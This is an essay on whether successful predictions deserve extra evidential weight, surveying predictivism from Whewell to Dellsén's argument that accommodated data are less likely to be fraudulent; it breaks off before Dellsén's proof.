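# Whether novel predictions deserve extra evidential weight when the predictor controls the evidence

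## Prediction, accommodation and control of the evidence

Predictivism is the view that data support a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted them than when its author designed it to fit them. William Whewell and John Herschel defended it in the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill answered that successful predictions served to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and in 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

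Both camps argued about the hypothesis and mostly took the data as given. In practice, whoever makes a prediction often produces the data too. A drug company expects its drug to work and pays for the trial. An AI developer may forecast its next model's test score and then run the test itself. Anyone who hears that such a forecast came true has to weigh the merit of a theory that predicted the result against the reliability of a report whose author wanted that result. Most of the literature concerns the merit of the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, starts from the reliability of the data and argues that accommodation has one advantage, which is that accommodated data are less likely to be fraudulent.

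### Three scientists

*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013), a survey of the debate, begins with three imaginary scientists. The first uses her theory to make a new prediction, tests it, and gets the predicted result. The second collects some evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third secretly does the same, then announces the result she already has as a prediction of her new theory and obtains it again.

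The third scientist has lied, but her lie may have no bearing on how good her theory is. Her data are real, she obtained them twice, and her theory fits them. She lied only about the order of events. The philosopher Gardner thought this kind of lie "akin to fabricating experimental results". Douglas and Magnus, who quote him, point out that his comparison makes sense only if predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it does. On the opposite view, which they call accommodationism, the three theories have equal support, and the third scientist misled her colleagues only about the history of her work.

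In this argument, a hypothesis accommodates data when someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data when it fits them without anyone having designed it to. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), warns that this sense of "predicts" is technical, because people commonly say that a theory predicts whatever follows from it. The predicted data need not lie in the future.

With these definitions the predictivist claim fits on one line. Let T be the theory, E the evidence, and O the statement that E went into the construction of T. Predictivists hold that

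P(T | E and not-O) > P(T | E and O),

which reads: given the evidence, the theory is more probable if its author did not build it from that evidence. The oddity is that O describes the theorist's past and nothing in the theory or the world it describes. Barnes brings out the pull of both sides with two financial advisers. Each can explain the price movements of the last five years in detail, but one gave his account before the five years began and the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would hire the first. Yet to prefer him is to let a fact about biography decide between two accounts that fit the same prices, and many philosophers reject predictivism for exactly that reason.

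### Data that the theorist knew but did not use

When Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos praised prediction, they had in mind temporal novelty, which requires that the data were not yet known when the theorist proposed the hypothesis. Outsiders can usually check this because papers and experiments carry dates. As an account of evidential support, however, temporal novelty awkwardly implies that a measurement would support the same theory less if somebody had happened to take it a year earlier. From the 1970s, philosophers therefore moved to use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not use the data to build the hypothesis, even if the data were already known.

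The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The point at which the planet comes nearest to the Sun, its perihelion, creeps forward a little every century, and by more than Newton's theory can explain. Urbain Le Verrier discovered the excess more than half a century before Albert Einstein completed general relativity. By 1915 astronomers put it at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. In November of that year Einstein derived 43 from his new theory. The result has no temporal novelty at all. On the usual account it does have use-novelty, and the formula in his paper, which Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate, makes it easy to see why. In each orbit the perihelion advances by

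3πα / a(1 − e²),

where the Sun's mass determines α, and a and e are the size and eccentricity of the planet's orbit. The formula contains no constant that Einstein could have adjusted until 43 came out. The same paper also doubled his earlier figure for how far the Sun bends a passing ray of light, to 1.7 seconds of arc. Nobody had yet measured that effect, so the new figure had both kinds of novelty.

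The claim that Einstein did not use Mercury needs some qualification. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein hoped that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the advance from a draft of the theory. The draft gave the same formula with 1.25 in place of 3, hence only 18 seconds per century, and Einstein later listed that figure among his reasons for abandoning the draft. So he never put the known value into the equations, but it played some part in his choice of which equations to keep. A theorist who rejects candidate theories until one yields the observed 43 seconds has used the data as surely as one who tunes a constant to fit it.

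Einstein did not quite do that. He kept working on the draft theory for two years after he had the figure of 18, so it cannot have influenced him much. On Weinstein's reconstruction, he abandoned the draft when he found that it failed for rotating frames of reference, and he connected the Mercury shortfall with that failure. The usual label is probably fair, if slightly generous, though Douglas and Magnus list the case among those historians still dispute.

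Historians can discuss the matter in this detail only because Besso's family kept some fifty pages of scratch calculations, which scholars first saw in the late 1980s. Use-novelty is harder to establish than temporal novelty because it depends on how the theorist reasoned, and a theorist may tailor a theory to a known fact without noticing. Dates remain useful because nobody can build a theory from data that do not exist yet, so genuine temporal novelty guarantees use-novelty. The third scientist exploits this inference by hiding her first experiment. Her data then seem to postdate her theory, and her audience concludes that she did not use them to build it, as it rightly would if the date were true.

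### Strong and weak predictivism

Predictivists disagree about where the extra weight comes from. Strong predictivists hold that prediction itself adds it, while weak predictivists hold that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory, and that this merit supports the theory. Harker, for example, takes predictive success as a fallible sign of explanatory power. Strong and weak predictivists disagree about an ideally informed judge, who can already see how well the theory explains things and how much room its author had to adjust it. Weak predictivists think she learns nothing about the theory's credibility from hearing that it predicted the data, whereas strong predictivists think this should still raise her confidence. Douglas and Magnus take a different position, that prediction is a sign of several merits and scientists can seldom inspect those merits directly.

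Neither version requires dismissing accommodated data. Some philosophers have dismissed such data, arguing that facts built into a hypothesis never had a chance to refute it. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is the number she computed. The teacher built the hypothesis from the data, yet the data support it about as well as data can support anything.

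The two versions have different consequences when the predictor also handles the evidence. If successful prediction is only a sign of merit, its evidential value depends on how hard it is to predict successfully without that merit, and someone who can influence the result may find this easy. Strong predictivists also face this difficulty, because having predicted the data can add support for a theory only if the data are genuine.

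### The likelihood ratio

Talk of more and less weight calls for a unit, and the likelihood ratio supplies one. It is the probability of a report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, in the form given in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online reference page, says how to apply it:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

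Suppose a chemist thinks a new catalyst has a one in five chance of working, which is odds of 1:4. The probability of a favourable report is 0.8 if the catalyst works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. A favourable report therefore moves her odds from 1:4 to 8:4, or 2:1, which is a probability of two in three. If a favourable report were just as likely for a useless catalyst as for a good one, the ratio would be 1 and the report would not change her probability.

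The ratio in this example measures the strength of a report as evidence. A favourable report about a useless catalyst can come from chance, a dirty flask or a dishonest assistant, and the figure of one in ten should include all three.

Data that everyone already knows cause a technical problem for the Bayesian account. Anyone who is certain of a fact gives it probability 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the fact doesn't support the hypothesis. By that reasoning, Mercury's orbit lent no support to general relativity. Weinstein, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, treats this as a standing objection to the account. Colin Howson's remedy is to use the probabilities a person would have assigned had she not known the fact. Weinstein doubts that attempts to solve the problem have succeeded, but Howson's convention works well enough for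 comparing the strength of reports.

### Four powers over the evidence

A predictor controls the evidence when they can bring about the outcome, record the data, score the result or decide what to publish. A guest who predicts that a party will end early can bring that about by fetching everyone's coats. A dieter who has promised to lose three kilos records the data when he weighs himself alone and writes down the number. An uncle who promised "a decent summer" scores the result when he decides in September whether the summer was decent. An angler who boasted about a lake decides what to publish when he shows his friends photographs only from the days he caught something.

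Researchers can also help bring about the events they predict. In the 1950s Leon Festinger and his colleagues predicted that members of a small group awaiting a catastrophe would seek converts once the prophecy failed, and then joined the group. According to Kelly (2025), in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one of the researchers, Henry Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. If Kelly is right, the observers helped to cause the behaviour that they reported as confirmation.

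A person can also predict without controlling anything that matters. Barnes's first adviser cannot move the market, and Einstein could not change Mercury's orbit. Einstein did have slight control over how the evidence was scored and what was reported. His formula gave 4 seconds of arc per century for the Earth and 1 for Mars, where astronomers had found 11 and 9, and he argued that those two observations deserved little weight because the orbits are so nearly circular. He closed the paper, however, by leaving the verdict to professional astronomers. He had also said nothing in print about the 18 seconds of 1913, but this did not hide the result for long, because anyone with the published equations could repeat the calculation. The astronomer Willem de Sitter did, and Johannes Droste reported the figure in a paper he submitted in December 1914.

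Some people control the evidence for predictions they didn't make. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed an eclipse to test Einstein's figure for the bending of light. Each produced a result that supported his figure, but a third set of images, from the Brazilian site, appeared to refute it. The astronomers discarded that set on the ground that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends that decision, while Hudson, another philosopher, finds historical evidence that there was reason to question it. Whoever is right, the people who had taken and measured the plates made the decision, not Einstein.

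Most experimenters have a good deal of control over their evidence, and having it is not misconduct. The first scientist in Douglas and Magnus is honest and tests her own prediction, so she may well run the apparatus, keep the notebook, judge whether the result fits and write the paper. The third scientist has the same control but uses it to hide an experiment. In both cases, a journal reader sees an announced prediction followed by a result that agrees with it.

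## Why a successful prediction may deserve extra weight

Whewell was defending the way scientists often explained their observations, which was to postulate things that nobody could observe. Critics objected that anyone could adjust such a hypothesis until it fitted the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell answered that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true.

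His conclusion is too strong. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, fitted the known planets and then correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt. But in 1846 astronomers found Neptune far from where the formula put it. Douglas and Magnus think it was easy to treat the two successes as flukes because no theory explained why the formula should hold.

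A more modest version of Whewell's claim is that false theories seldom predict surprising results, so a surprising success has a high likelihood ratio. But this does not yet favour prediction over explaining a known result, because neither probability in the ratio depends on when the theorist learned of the result. By this reasoning, Mill was right to think it strange that "scientific thinkers" should lay much stress on a coincidence between a prophecy and the event.

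Keynes tried to explain why prediction nevertheless looks better. When someone proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, existing knowledge usually gives it some support, and that support still counts after the data arrive. A hypothesis built to fit the data may have no other support. In that case, the hypothesis proposed beforehand is better supported, but only because of the earlier knowledge. If it was only a guess, Keynes wrote, the luck of having preceded the data "adds nothing whatever to its value".

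Howson put this in terms of probability. In a made-up example, two rival theories each start with a probability of 20 per cent. The rigid theory entails that a measurement will come out at 7. The flexible theory allows any whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and its supporters fill in 7 only after seeing the measurement come out at 7. Both theories now entail the result, but the flexible theory with a 7 in it had a probability of only 2 per cent at the start. The rigid theory was ten times as probable as that version before the measurement, and it still is afterwards. If a supporter of the flexible theory had guessed 7 the day before, that version would still have started at 2 per cent.

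Peter Achinstein also thinks the appeal of predictivism is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, he attributes that appeal to other factors, such as the procedure used to select the evidence.

### Whether accommodated data count at all

Ronald Giere, like some others, gave accommodated data no weight at all, arguing that they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Most predictivists now do not go that far.

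Howson's counterexample uses an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone makes 1,000 draws, noting each ticket's colour and putting it back, and 600 of the draws are black. She then proposes that 60 per cent of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. She built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well by ordinary statistical standards.

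Howson argued that Giere confused an experiment with its outcome. The draws could have come out differently, even though the outcome that did occur could not refute a hypothesis made to match it. Giere's reasoning requires that the hypothesis would have fitted "no matter what", a phrase Mayo finds ambiguous. The hypothesis would have fitted whatever the data were, because the experimenter would have proposed 40 per cent if she had drawn 400 black tickets. But the fit still depended on whether the hypothesis was true. If the urn had held 30 per cent black tickets, she would almost never have drawn 600, and so would almost never have proposed 60 per cent.

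The urn works as an example because the experimenter knows that the draws are independent and that each has the same chance of being black. If someone had kept laying black tickets on top, we would learn little about the urn from the same 600. Accommodated data can therefore give strong support when there is good independent reason to trust the model they go into. Predictivists still have to explain why prediction should ever do better.

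### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, finds a gap in the standard argument against giving successful predictions extra weight. According to that argument, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, so it cannot matter whether the theorist knew the evidence beforehand. Maher accepts the premise but points out that a judge who knows how the theorist arrived at the hypothesis can count that as evidence too.

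Maher illustrates this with two people and a coin. A man watches 99 tosses, which land in an apparently random order. When asked for the first 100 results, he lists those 99 and predicts heads for the next toss. A woman writes down all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 tosses match her list, which also has heads for the hundredth. Both have now asserted the same 100 results, with the same 99 tosses as evidence. The people Maher asked gave the man's prediction of heads a probability of about a half and the woman's a probability close to one.

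The arithmetic supports them. Suppose each person's method is either completely reliable or no better than guessing. A reliable method is certain to get all 99 tosses right, while a guesser has a probability of (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6.3 × 10²⁹, of doing so. Her success therefore favours a reliable method by a likelihood ratio of 2⁹⁹. Even someone who initially gave such a method odds of one to a trillion trillion should now give it odds of about 630,000 to 1 in favour, and so should be nearly certain of heads.

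The man who watched the first 99 tosses can report their results whether or not he has a reliable method of prediction. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. It doesn't change the odds that he has such a method, and the hundredth toss remains an even bet.

Maher uses the history of the periodic table as a real example. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in a table and described three more that he thought must fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical, as they had been of a similar scheme that John Newlands presented a few years earlier. Then they found gallium and later scandium, which matched two of Mendeleev's descriptions. Confidence in his third prediction rose sharply, and the Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before chemists found the third element, germanium. Maher argues that the increase from 62 known elements to 64 is much too small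 to explain this rise in confidence, so chemists must have concluded that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method after all.

Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much Mendeleev's successful predictions impressed chemists at the time. Douglas and Magnus mention that some of his other predictions were wrong, and anyone who judges his method by its record should count those too.

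On Maher's account, prediction has no advantage once the judge is certain how reliable the method is. If she already knows that it is perfect or worthless, she learns nothing about it from another success. The advantage can also reverse. Maher imagines an experimenter who privately tosses a coin 100 times beforehand. If the last toss is heads, he shows the subject the first 99 results. If it is tails, he asks the subject to predict all 100. Anyone who knows this should expect a subject who has correctly predicted the first 99 tosses to be wrong if he predicts heads for the last.

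Barnes raises another difficulty: the successful predictor may have been one of many people who tried. Among 1,024 people who each guess ten tosses, one on average will get all ten right, and that person deserves no more trust than a lottery winner. Only an absurdly large crowd would be likely to produce 99 correct guesses this way. But predictions in science and business are rarely that improbable, and the audience may not know how many others tried.

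### Arbitrary conjunctions and fudged theories

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. As before, one person has watched the tosses and the other predicted them, and both expect the alternation to continue. Now there seems to be little reason to trust one more than the other about the hundredth toss.

Lange concludes that a successful prediction's extra weight depends on whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims so unrelated that confirming one gives no reason to believe the next. "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number" is an example. A random-looking list of 99 results plus "heads" appears to be another. When somebody predicts such a list correctly, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects its items. With the alternating tosses, we can already see the connection, so a correct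 prediction adds no extra weight.

Lange suggests that in real science, people who accommodate data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. Hendrik Lorentz, for example, added to his electrodynamics the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. He did this to explain why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium supposed to carry light. On Lange's reading, evidence for either the contraction or the electrodynamics did nothing to support the other, and Einstein rejected the combination essentially for that reason.

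Peter Lipton explains the extra weight by the theorist's motives. A scientist who is accommodating a result knows what answer she has to reach, and in Lipton's words "she does whatever it takes to get it". She may distort the theory in the process. Supporters of the phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When some things were found to gain weight as they burn, supporters could save the theory by supposing that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the new fact but clashed with everything else people believed about substances. A scientist who makes a prediction does not yet know the right answer, so she has no motive to fudge the theory to reach it.

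If scientists can see that a theory has been fudged, however, they don't need to know whether the theory or the result came first. A chemist can object to a substance with negative weight without knowing when or why a colleague proposed it. Lipton replies that scientists are imperfect judges of fudging, especially in their own work, and that a theorist may honestly find her adjustment natural when others would find it forced. Others who know that she predicted the result can then learn something about the theory that they might have missed. The better they can judge the theory's coherence for themselves, the less they gain from knowing that she predicted the result.

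### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify overfitting as a more measurable fault. Measurements contain errors, so even the correct theory will not fit them perfectly. A theorist who insists on a perfect fit will build the errors into her theory, and it will do worse on the next set of measurements. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting.

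One safeguard is a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve of that type) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, such as the slope and height of a straight line. Suppose that the first term is −14 for the best straight line, which has two adjustable quantities, and −9 for the best of a family of wavy curves with ten. The wavy curve fits the data better. But it scores −19 and the line scores −16, so the line is the better bet for future measurements.

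Hitchcock and Sober describe two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny formed her theory from the early part of the data and correctly predicted the rest, while Annie saw all of it before forming hers. If outsiders know nothing about the two theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit, and so a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's in future. If outsiders can calculate Akaike scores for both theories, they should judge by the scores instead. And if Penny and Annie proposed the same theory, it makes no difference that Penny predicted data Annie had already seen.

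Accommodating data carries negligible risk in simple cases. If a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, she has accommodated her data, but no one would ask her to predict the width first.

Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula can replace prediction so easily. Akaike's result holds only under certain assumptions, and the formula cannot show that they are met. The formula also depends on an honest count of adjustable quantities. A theorist can fix the values of nine of the ten quantities in her wavy curve and present it as having only one that is adjustable. Sometimes she has good reasons for those values, and no formal rule separates good reasons from bad ones. A correct prediction is useful here because a curve fitted to the errors in the old data will usually miss the new data, however she counts its adjustable quantities.

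They also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland, who made a similar point in 1989 about neural networks that learn to tell rocks from mines by sonar. A network with too much internal structure can encode each training example separately and then fail on new ones, while a simpler one can succeed only by finding a general pattern.

### Severe tests

For Mayo, prediction matters because it often goes with a severe test, one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. But either can occur without the other. A teacher's figure for the class average passes a severe test even though the teacher calculated it from the scores. Someone who predicts rain in Bergen in November makes a genuine prediction, but it will come true whatever theory of the weather she holds.

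Severity also explains why one kind of accommodation is rightly distrusted. Mayo uses a 1950s study in which researchers compared many features of infant care, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. They found a number of high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. If researchers make 200 comparisons among unrelated things, and chance alone produces a "significant" result one time in twenty, they should expect about ten such results. A hypothesis they pick afterwards because it is among the ten has not passed a severe test, since the search would probably have turned up something of the sort anyway. If they had instead named one correlation in advance, the chance of finding it by luck would have been one in twenty.

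Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently for the class average and for cases like the infant study. For the average, she asks whether this particular hypothesis could have fitted the data if it were false, while for the infant study she asks how easily the whole procedure could have produced some hypothesis that fits. Mayo agrees that she uses two versions but maintains that they express one idea.

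On her view, the advantage of prediction disappears once we know how severe the test was. An accommodated hypothesis that passed a severe test is better supported than a predicted one that passed an easy test. Douglas and Magnus reply that we can know how severe a test was only if we account for every source of error. Scientists can sometimes do this in a controlled experiment, but often cannot elsewhere.

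### What the data were needed for

John Worrall thinks we should ask which part of a theory the data support, and that the timing of the evidence is irrelevant. He divides a theory into a core and adjustable quantities that the core doesn't determine. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, is the claim that light is a periodic disturbance in some medium. This claim doesn't determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands that result.

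The bands support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength only if there is already reason to believe that light is a wave. They don't provide that reason themselves, because the physicist used them to set a value that the core left open. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. Once the wavelength is set, the theory also entails what the same light will do when it passes through a single slit. The physicist didn't use the single-slit result to set any value, so if it matches the prediction, it supports the core as well as the wavelength.

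A result can also follow more or less directly from a theory's core. The planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. If the Earth and the planets all orbit the Sun, this must happen whenever one planet overtakes another. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, could reproduce the effect only by adding circles to the planets' paths and adjusting the sizes of those circles. The backward motion therefore supported Copernicus unconditionally and Ptolemy only conditionally, even though astronomers had known about it long before either theory.

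In his later work, Worrall asks whether the data were needed to construct the theory. A theorist may have used data that weren't needed. Historians can argue about how much the known 43 seconds of arc for Mercury guided Einstein, but his formula had no adjustable parameter that could be set to fit that number. By Worrall's later test, Mercury's orbit therefore fully supports general relativity, regardless of Besso's scratch calculations. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler objects that Worrall treats these two tests as one, though they are incompatible. He adds that if the theorist's use of the data does matter, then data that did not yet exist should impress us most, because nobody could have used them.

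Worrall (2013), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own. He also rejects Lange's explanation of the coin tosses. Worrall's account is the most exact of these when a theory has a clear mathematical form. But Douglas and Magnus point out that many theories lack one, and then nobody can say with confidence which parts of the theory were filled in using the data. In such cases, the fact that the theory came before the data may be the best available evidence that no part was filled in this way.

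### Whether a fully informed judge would still care

All these explanations treat a successful prediction as indirect evidence of something else, so it counts for less as the judge learns more about that thing directly. Robin Collins, a critic of predictivism, thinks the important question is whether prediction should count for someone who already knows the relevant features of the theory, and he thinks it should not.

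Roger White disagrees, and compares a theorist to an archer. If an archer's arrow is in the bullseye and nobody painted the target around it afterwards, that is some evidence that her aim is good. White argues that even a judge with all the evidence available to science could not be quite sure how good a theorist's aim is, because it depends on instruments, senses and habits of reasoning whose reliability nobody can fully inspect. A successful prediction would therefore still give the judge some evidence about the theorist's aim. If White is right, strong predictivism still holds to a small degree, but it depends on the same uncertainty about methods that Maher relied on, and would not hold for a judge who was also certain how reliable those methods were.

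Barnes considers a scientist who stakes her credibility on a theory before the evidence is in. If she is competent, her colleagues can infer that she has reasons for endorsing it, even if they don't know what those reasons are. When the evidence then confirms her prediction, it also supports her reasons, which in turn support the theory. An endorsement based on the evidence itself doesn't provide this additional support. Keynes's explanation is similar, but Barnes thinks the hidden reasons justify valuing predictions. The additional support is available only to people who treat other scientists' opinions as evidence.

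Douglas and Magnus object that no working scientist is fully informed, and that the proposed substitutes for prediction can be harder to assess than prediction. For example, quantum mechanics made successful predictions from the start, but physicists came to regard it as explanatory partly because it changed their ideas about what an explanation is.

### What scientists think

Stephen Brush, a historian of science, looked for signs that scientists had given predictions extra weight. He concluded that physicists did not count the 1919 light-bending result more heavily in favour of general relativity because it was new. Worrall reached a similar conclusion about Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light, which entails that a bright spot will appear at the centre of a round object's shadow. A test confirmed this, but the French Academy's prize commission of 1819 paid more attention to how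 well Fresnel explained already known patterns at the edges of shadows. Brush thinks Mendeleev's predictions did help to win over chemists because they were new, but Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute this.

Such cases show only indirectly what a few prominent people think. Schindler therefore surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. He recruited them through email lists, social media and heads of department. He asked them which is better evidence for a scientific theory and offered three answers.

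| Answer | Natural scientists (214) | Social scientists (278) | Philosophers (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted by the theory | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena explained by the theory | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| They count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |

Natural scientists who preferred one kind of evidence chose prediction by nearly five to one. It is less certain that a majority of all natural scientists would choose it, because the sample was not random, and even a random sample of 214 has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 18-point gap between natural and social scientists is too large to be due to chance alone, though it could partly reflect who chose to answer. The natural scientists in the sample were on average nine years younger than the social scientists.

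Schindler offers two explanations for the gap, though his data don't show which is right. Social scientists may undervalue prediction, and this may harm their fields, as the many failures to replicate published findings suggest. Or they may have learned not to demand reliable predictions because the things they study have too many interacting causes for such predictions to be common.

He also asked about ad hoc hypotheses, which people introduce to save a theory from refutation. People who value prediction mainly as protection against such hypotheses, as Popper did, ought to dislike them. Only 26 per cent of natural scientists and 25 per cent of social scientists said that nobody should ever use one. Most accepted them under certain conditions, for instance when the hypothesis is testable, temporary or openly labelled as ad hoc. Their attitude is milder than Popper's, but they could still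 welcome a successful prediction as a sign that the theory didn't need an ad hoc hypothesis.

Schindler's survey does not show whether respondents think it matters if a theorist used known phenomena to build a theory, which is the distinction that most philosophers in the predictivism debate now care about. People in a pilot found the word "accommodation" confusing, so Schindler asked about known phenomena that a theory "explains", and respondents therefore compared new phenomena with old ones. An anonymous reviewer also suggested that some respondents may have assumed that new phenomena provide a stricter test. Schindler thinks this unlikely because the question did not mention strictness, but people can associate novelty with strictness without being told to.

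### The data behind the arguments

None of Schindler's questions raised the possibility that the reported phenomena were false, and the philosophers' examples leave it out too. Maher assumes that nobody made a mistake in recording the tosses, and his proof treats the evidence as certainly true, which he calls an idealization. Howson's draws from the urn and the measurements shared by Penny and Annie are also genuine. Mayo's definition of a severe test could cover a researcher who would have reported success whatever happened, but in her infant-care example the correlations really are in the data, and the fault is in how people chose among them.

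Lipton's argument depends most clearly on this assumption. His predictor has no motive to fudge her theory because she does not yet know the result. But when she runs the experiment, she knows which result she needs, and Dellsén argues that this gives her a motive to fudge the data.

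## The argument that prediction invites fabricated data

Dellsén argues that data are less likely to be accurate when they were predicted than when they were accommodated. A scientist who has predicted a result can gain by making the data fit, whereas one who is accommodating data can change the hypothesis instead. On this argument, anyone who has less confidence in the data should also have less confidence in the hypothesis.

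In his Cambridge talk *A surprising epistemic advantage of accommodation over prediction*, Dellsén (2019) called accommodation's advantage "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. He posted the paper as a preprint in July 2021, and *Philosophers' Imprint* published it in July 2025. His view, which he calls anti-fraud accommodationism, goes further than the equal treatment that Douglas and Magnus call accommodationism. Like a weak predictivist, he treats how a theory came about as a sign of something else, in his case the accuracy of the data. He also finds it plausible that some version of weak predictivism is true. The two views are compatible because a successful prediction can be a sign of both a better theory and worse data.

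### The motive to falsify data

Dellsén defines fraud as the deceptive reporting of inaccurate data. A scientist fabricates data by inventing them, and manipulates data by distorting real measurements, either by changing values or, more commonly, by leaving out the ones that don't fit. A researcher who drops three awkward readings from a published series has therefore manipulated it. It is less clear that the definition covers someone who leaves a whole failed study unpublished, because nothing she published is inaccurate.

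Dellsén also counts unintentional distortion as fraud. Scientists sometimes see what they expect to see and sincerely report it, which gives their readers false data. He lets anyone who dislikes calling this deception say "mislead" instead. Including these cases makes his claim much easier to believe, because far more scientists have hopes about their results than would knowingly lie about them.

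Suppose an agronomist, Ruth, announces that a soil bacterium makes barley ripen earlier, then runs a field trial. If the treated plots ripen early, she can publish a paper. If they don't, she may have little to publish, because a failed prediction often supports no statistically significant conclusion, and even when it does, people tend to find that conclusion less interesting than the original hypothesis. She may also have money or her reputation at stake.

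Her colleague Karl records ripening dates on similar plots with no hypothesis in mind. If the treated barley ripens early, he proposes that the bacterium speeds ripening, and if it ripens late, he proposes the opposite. He can always fit his hypothesis to his data honestly, so he has no reason to alter the data to get a match. Dellsén accepts that Karl may still have made mistakes, or falsified the dates for some unrelated reason, such as a self-destructive streak. But the same could be true of Ruth, who also has a motive to make her data fit her prediction.

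Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, thinks this makes accommodators look more disinterested than they are. Researchers prefer some hypotheses to others, perhaps because those hypotheses are simple, surprising, beautiful or consistent with their other work. If 37 of Karl's 40 plots lie on a neat curve, he may be tempted to leave out the other three. Choi expects Dellsén to answer that predictors have such preferences too, and accepts that accommodated data could still be more trustworthy. His main objection is that preregistration gives predictions the same protection.

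### Whether the order or the use of the data matters

Dellsén's definition of prediction raises a difficulty. Like most recent philosophers, he requires only use-novelty, so Einstein's result for Mercury counts as a prediction. But the astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century had no predictor's motive for fraud. They could not have falsified their figures to favour general relativity, because the theory didn't exist yet.

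Dellsén argues that accommodators lack a motive to fabricate data because they obtain the data before they formulate the hypothesis. That explanation is convincing, but it applies equally to old data that a theorist did not use. So the argument seems to need temporal novelty, together with some control of the evidence. The data are suspect if someone who already hoped for a particular result could have influenced them.

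Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, extend the argument in a way that supports this reading. They distinguish accommodation from "post hoc prediction", in which researchers see a result first and then derive it from existing theory and evidence, without using the result as a premise. They think either one makes fraud less likely than a prediction announced in advance does. If they are right, the data are safer because the result came before the hypothesis, whether or not anyone used the result to build it.

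The advantage Dellsén claims for accommodation also depends on readers knowing that the data were accommodated. He sets aside the possibility that scientists lie about this, which is a major limitation in a paper about fraud. If accommodation earned extra trust, Ruth could invent her ripening dates and say that the pattern had surprised her. A dated notebook might show when she took her measurements, but not that she had no hypothesis at the time. The third scientist in Douglas and Magnus's story tells the opposite lie, passing off accommodation as prediction. If her colleagues believe her, they may think better of her theory, but by Dellsén's reasoning they should trust her data slightly less than if she had told the truth.

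### Jeffrey conditionalization

For his second step, Dellsén needs a rule for revising belief when the data may be false. The usual Bayesian rule treats the data as certain. After someone learns D, her new probability for a hypothesis H is her old probability for H given D. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for people who become more or less confident of D without becoming certain:

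new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not-D) × new P(not-D).

This is Jeffrey conditionalization, which gives a weighted average. Suppose a traveller hears a crackling announcement and is 70 per cent sure that it cancelled her train. The probability that she will miss dinner is 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't, so her overall probability of missing dinner is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. If the announcement had been perfectly clear, the weights would have been 1 and 0, and Jeffrey's rule would have given the same answer as the usual rule.

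Dellsén thinks Jeffrey's rule is right for reported data in general, because nobody should be absolutely certain of them. Certainty would mean ruling out in advance that the scientist had made a mistake or lied. The usual rule would also hide the difference that interests him, since it treats Ruth's data and Karl's as equally certain.

### The three conditions and the proof

Dellsén proves his result under three conditions.

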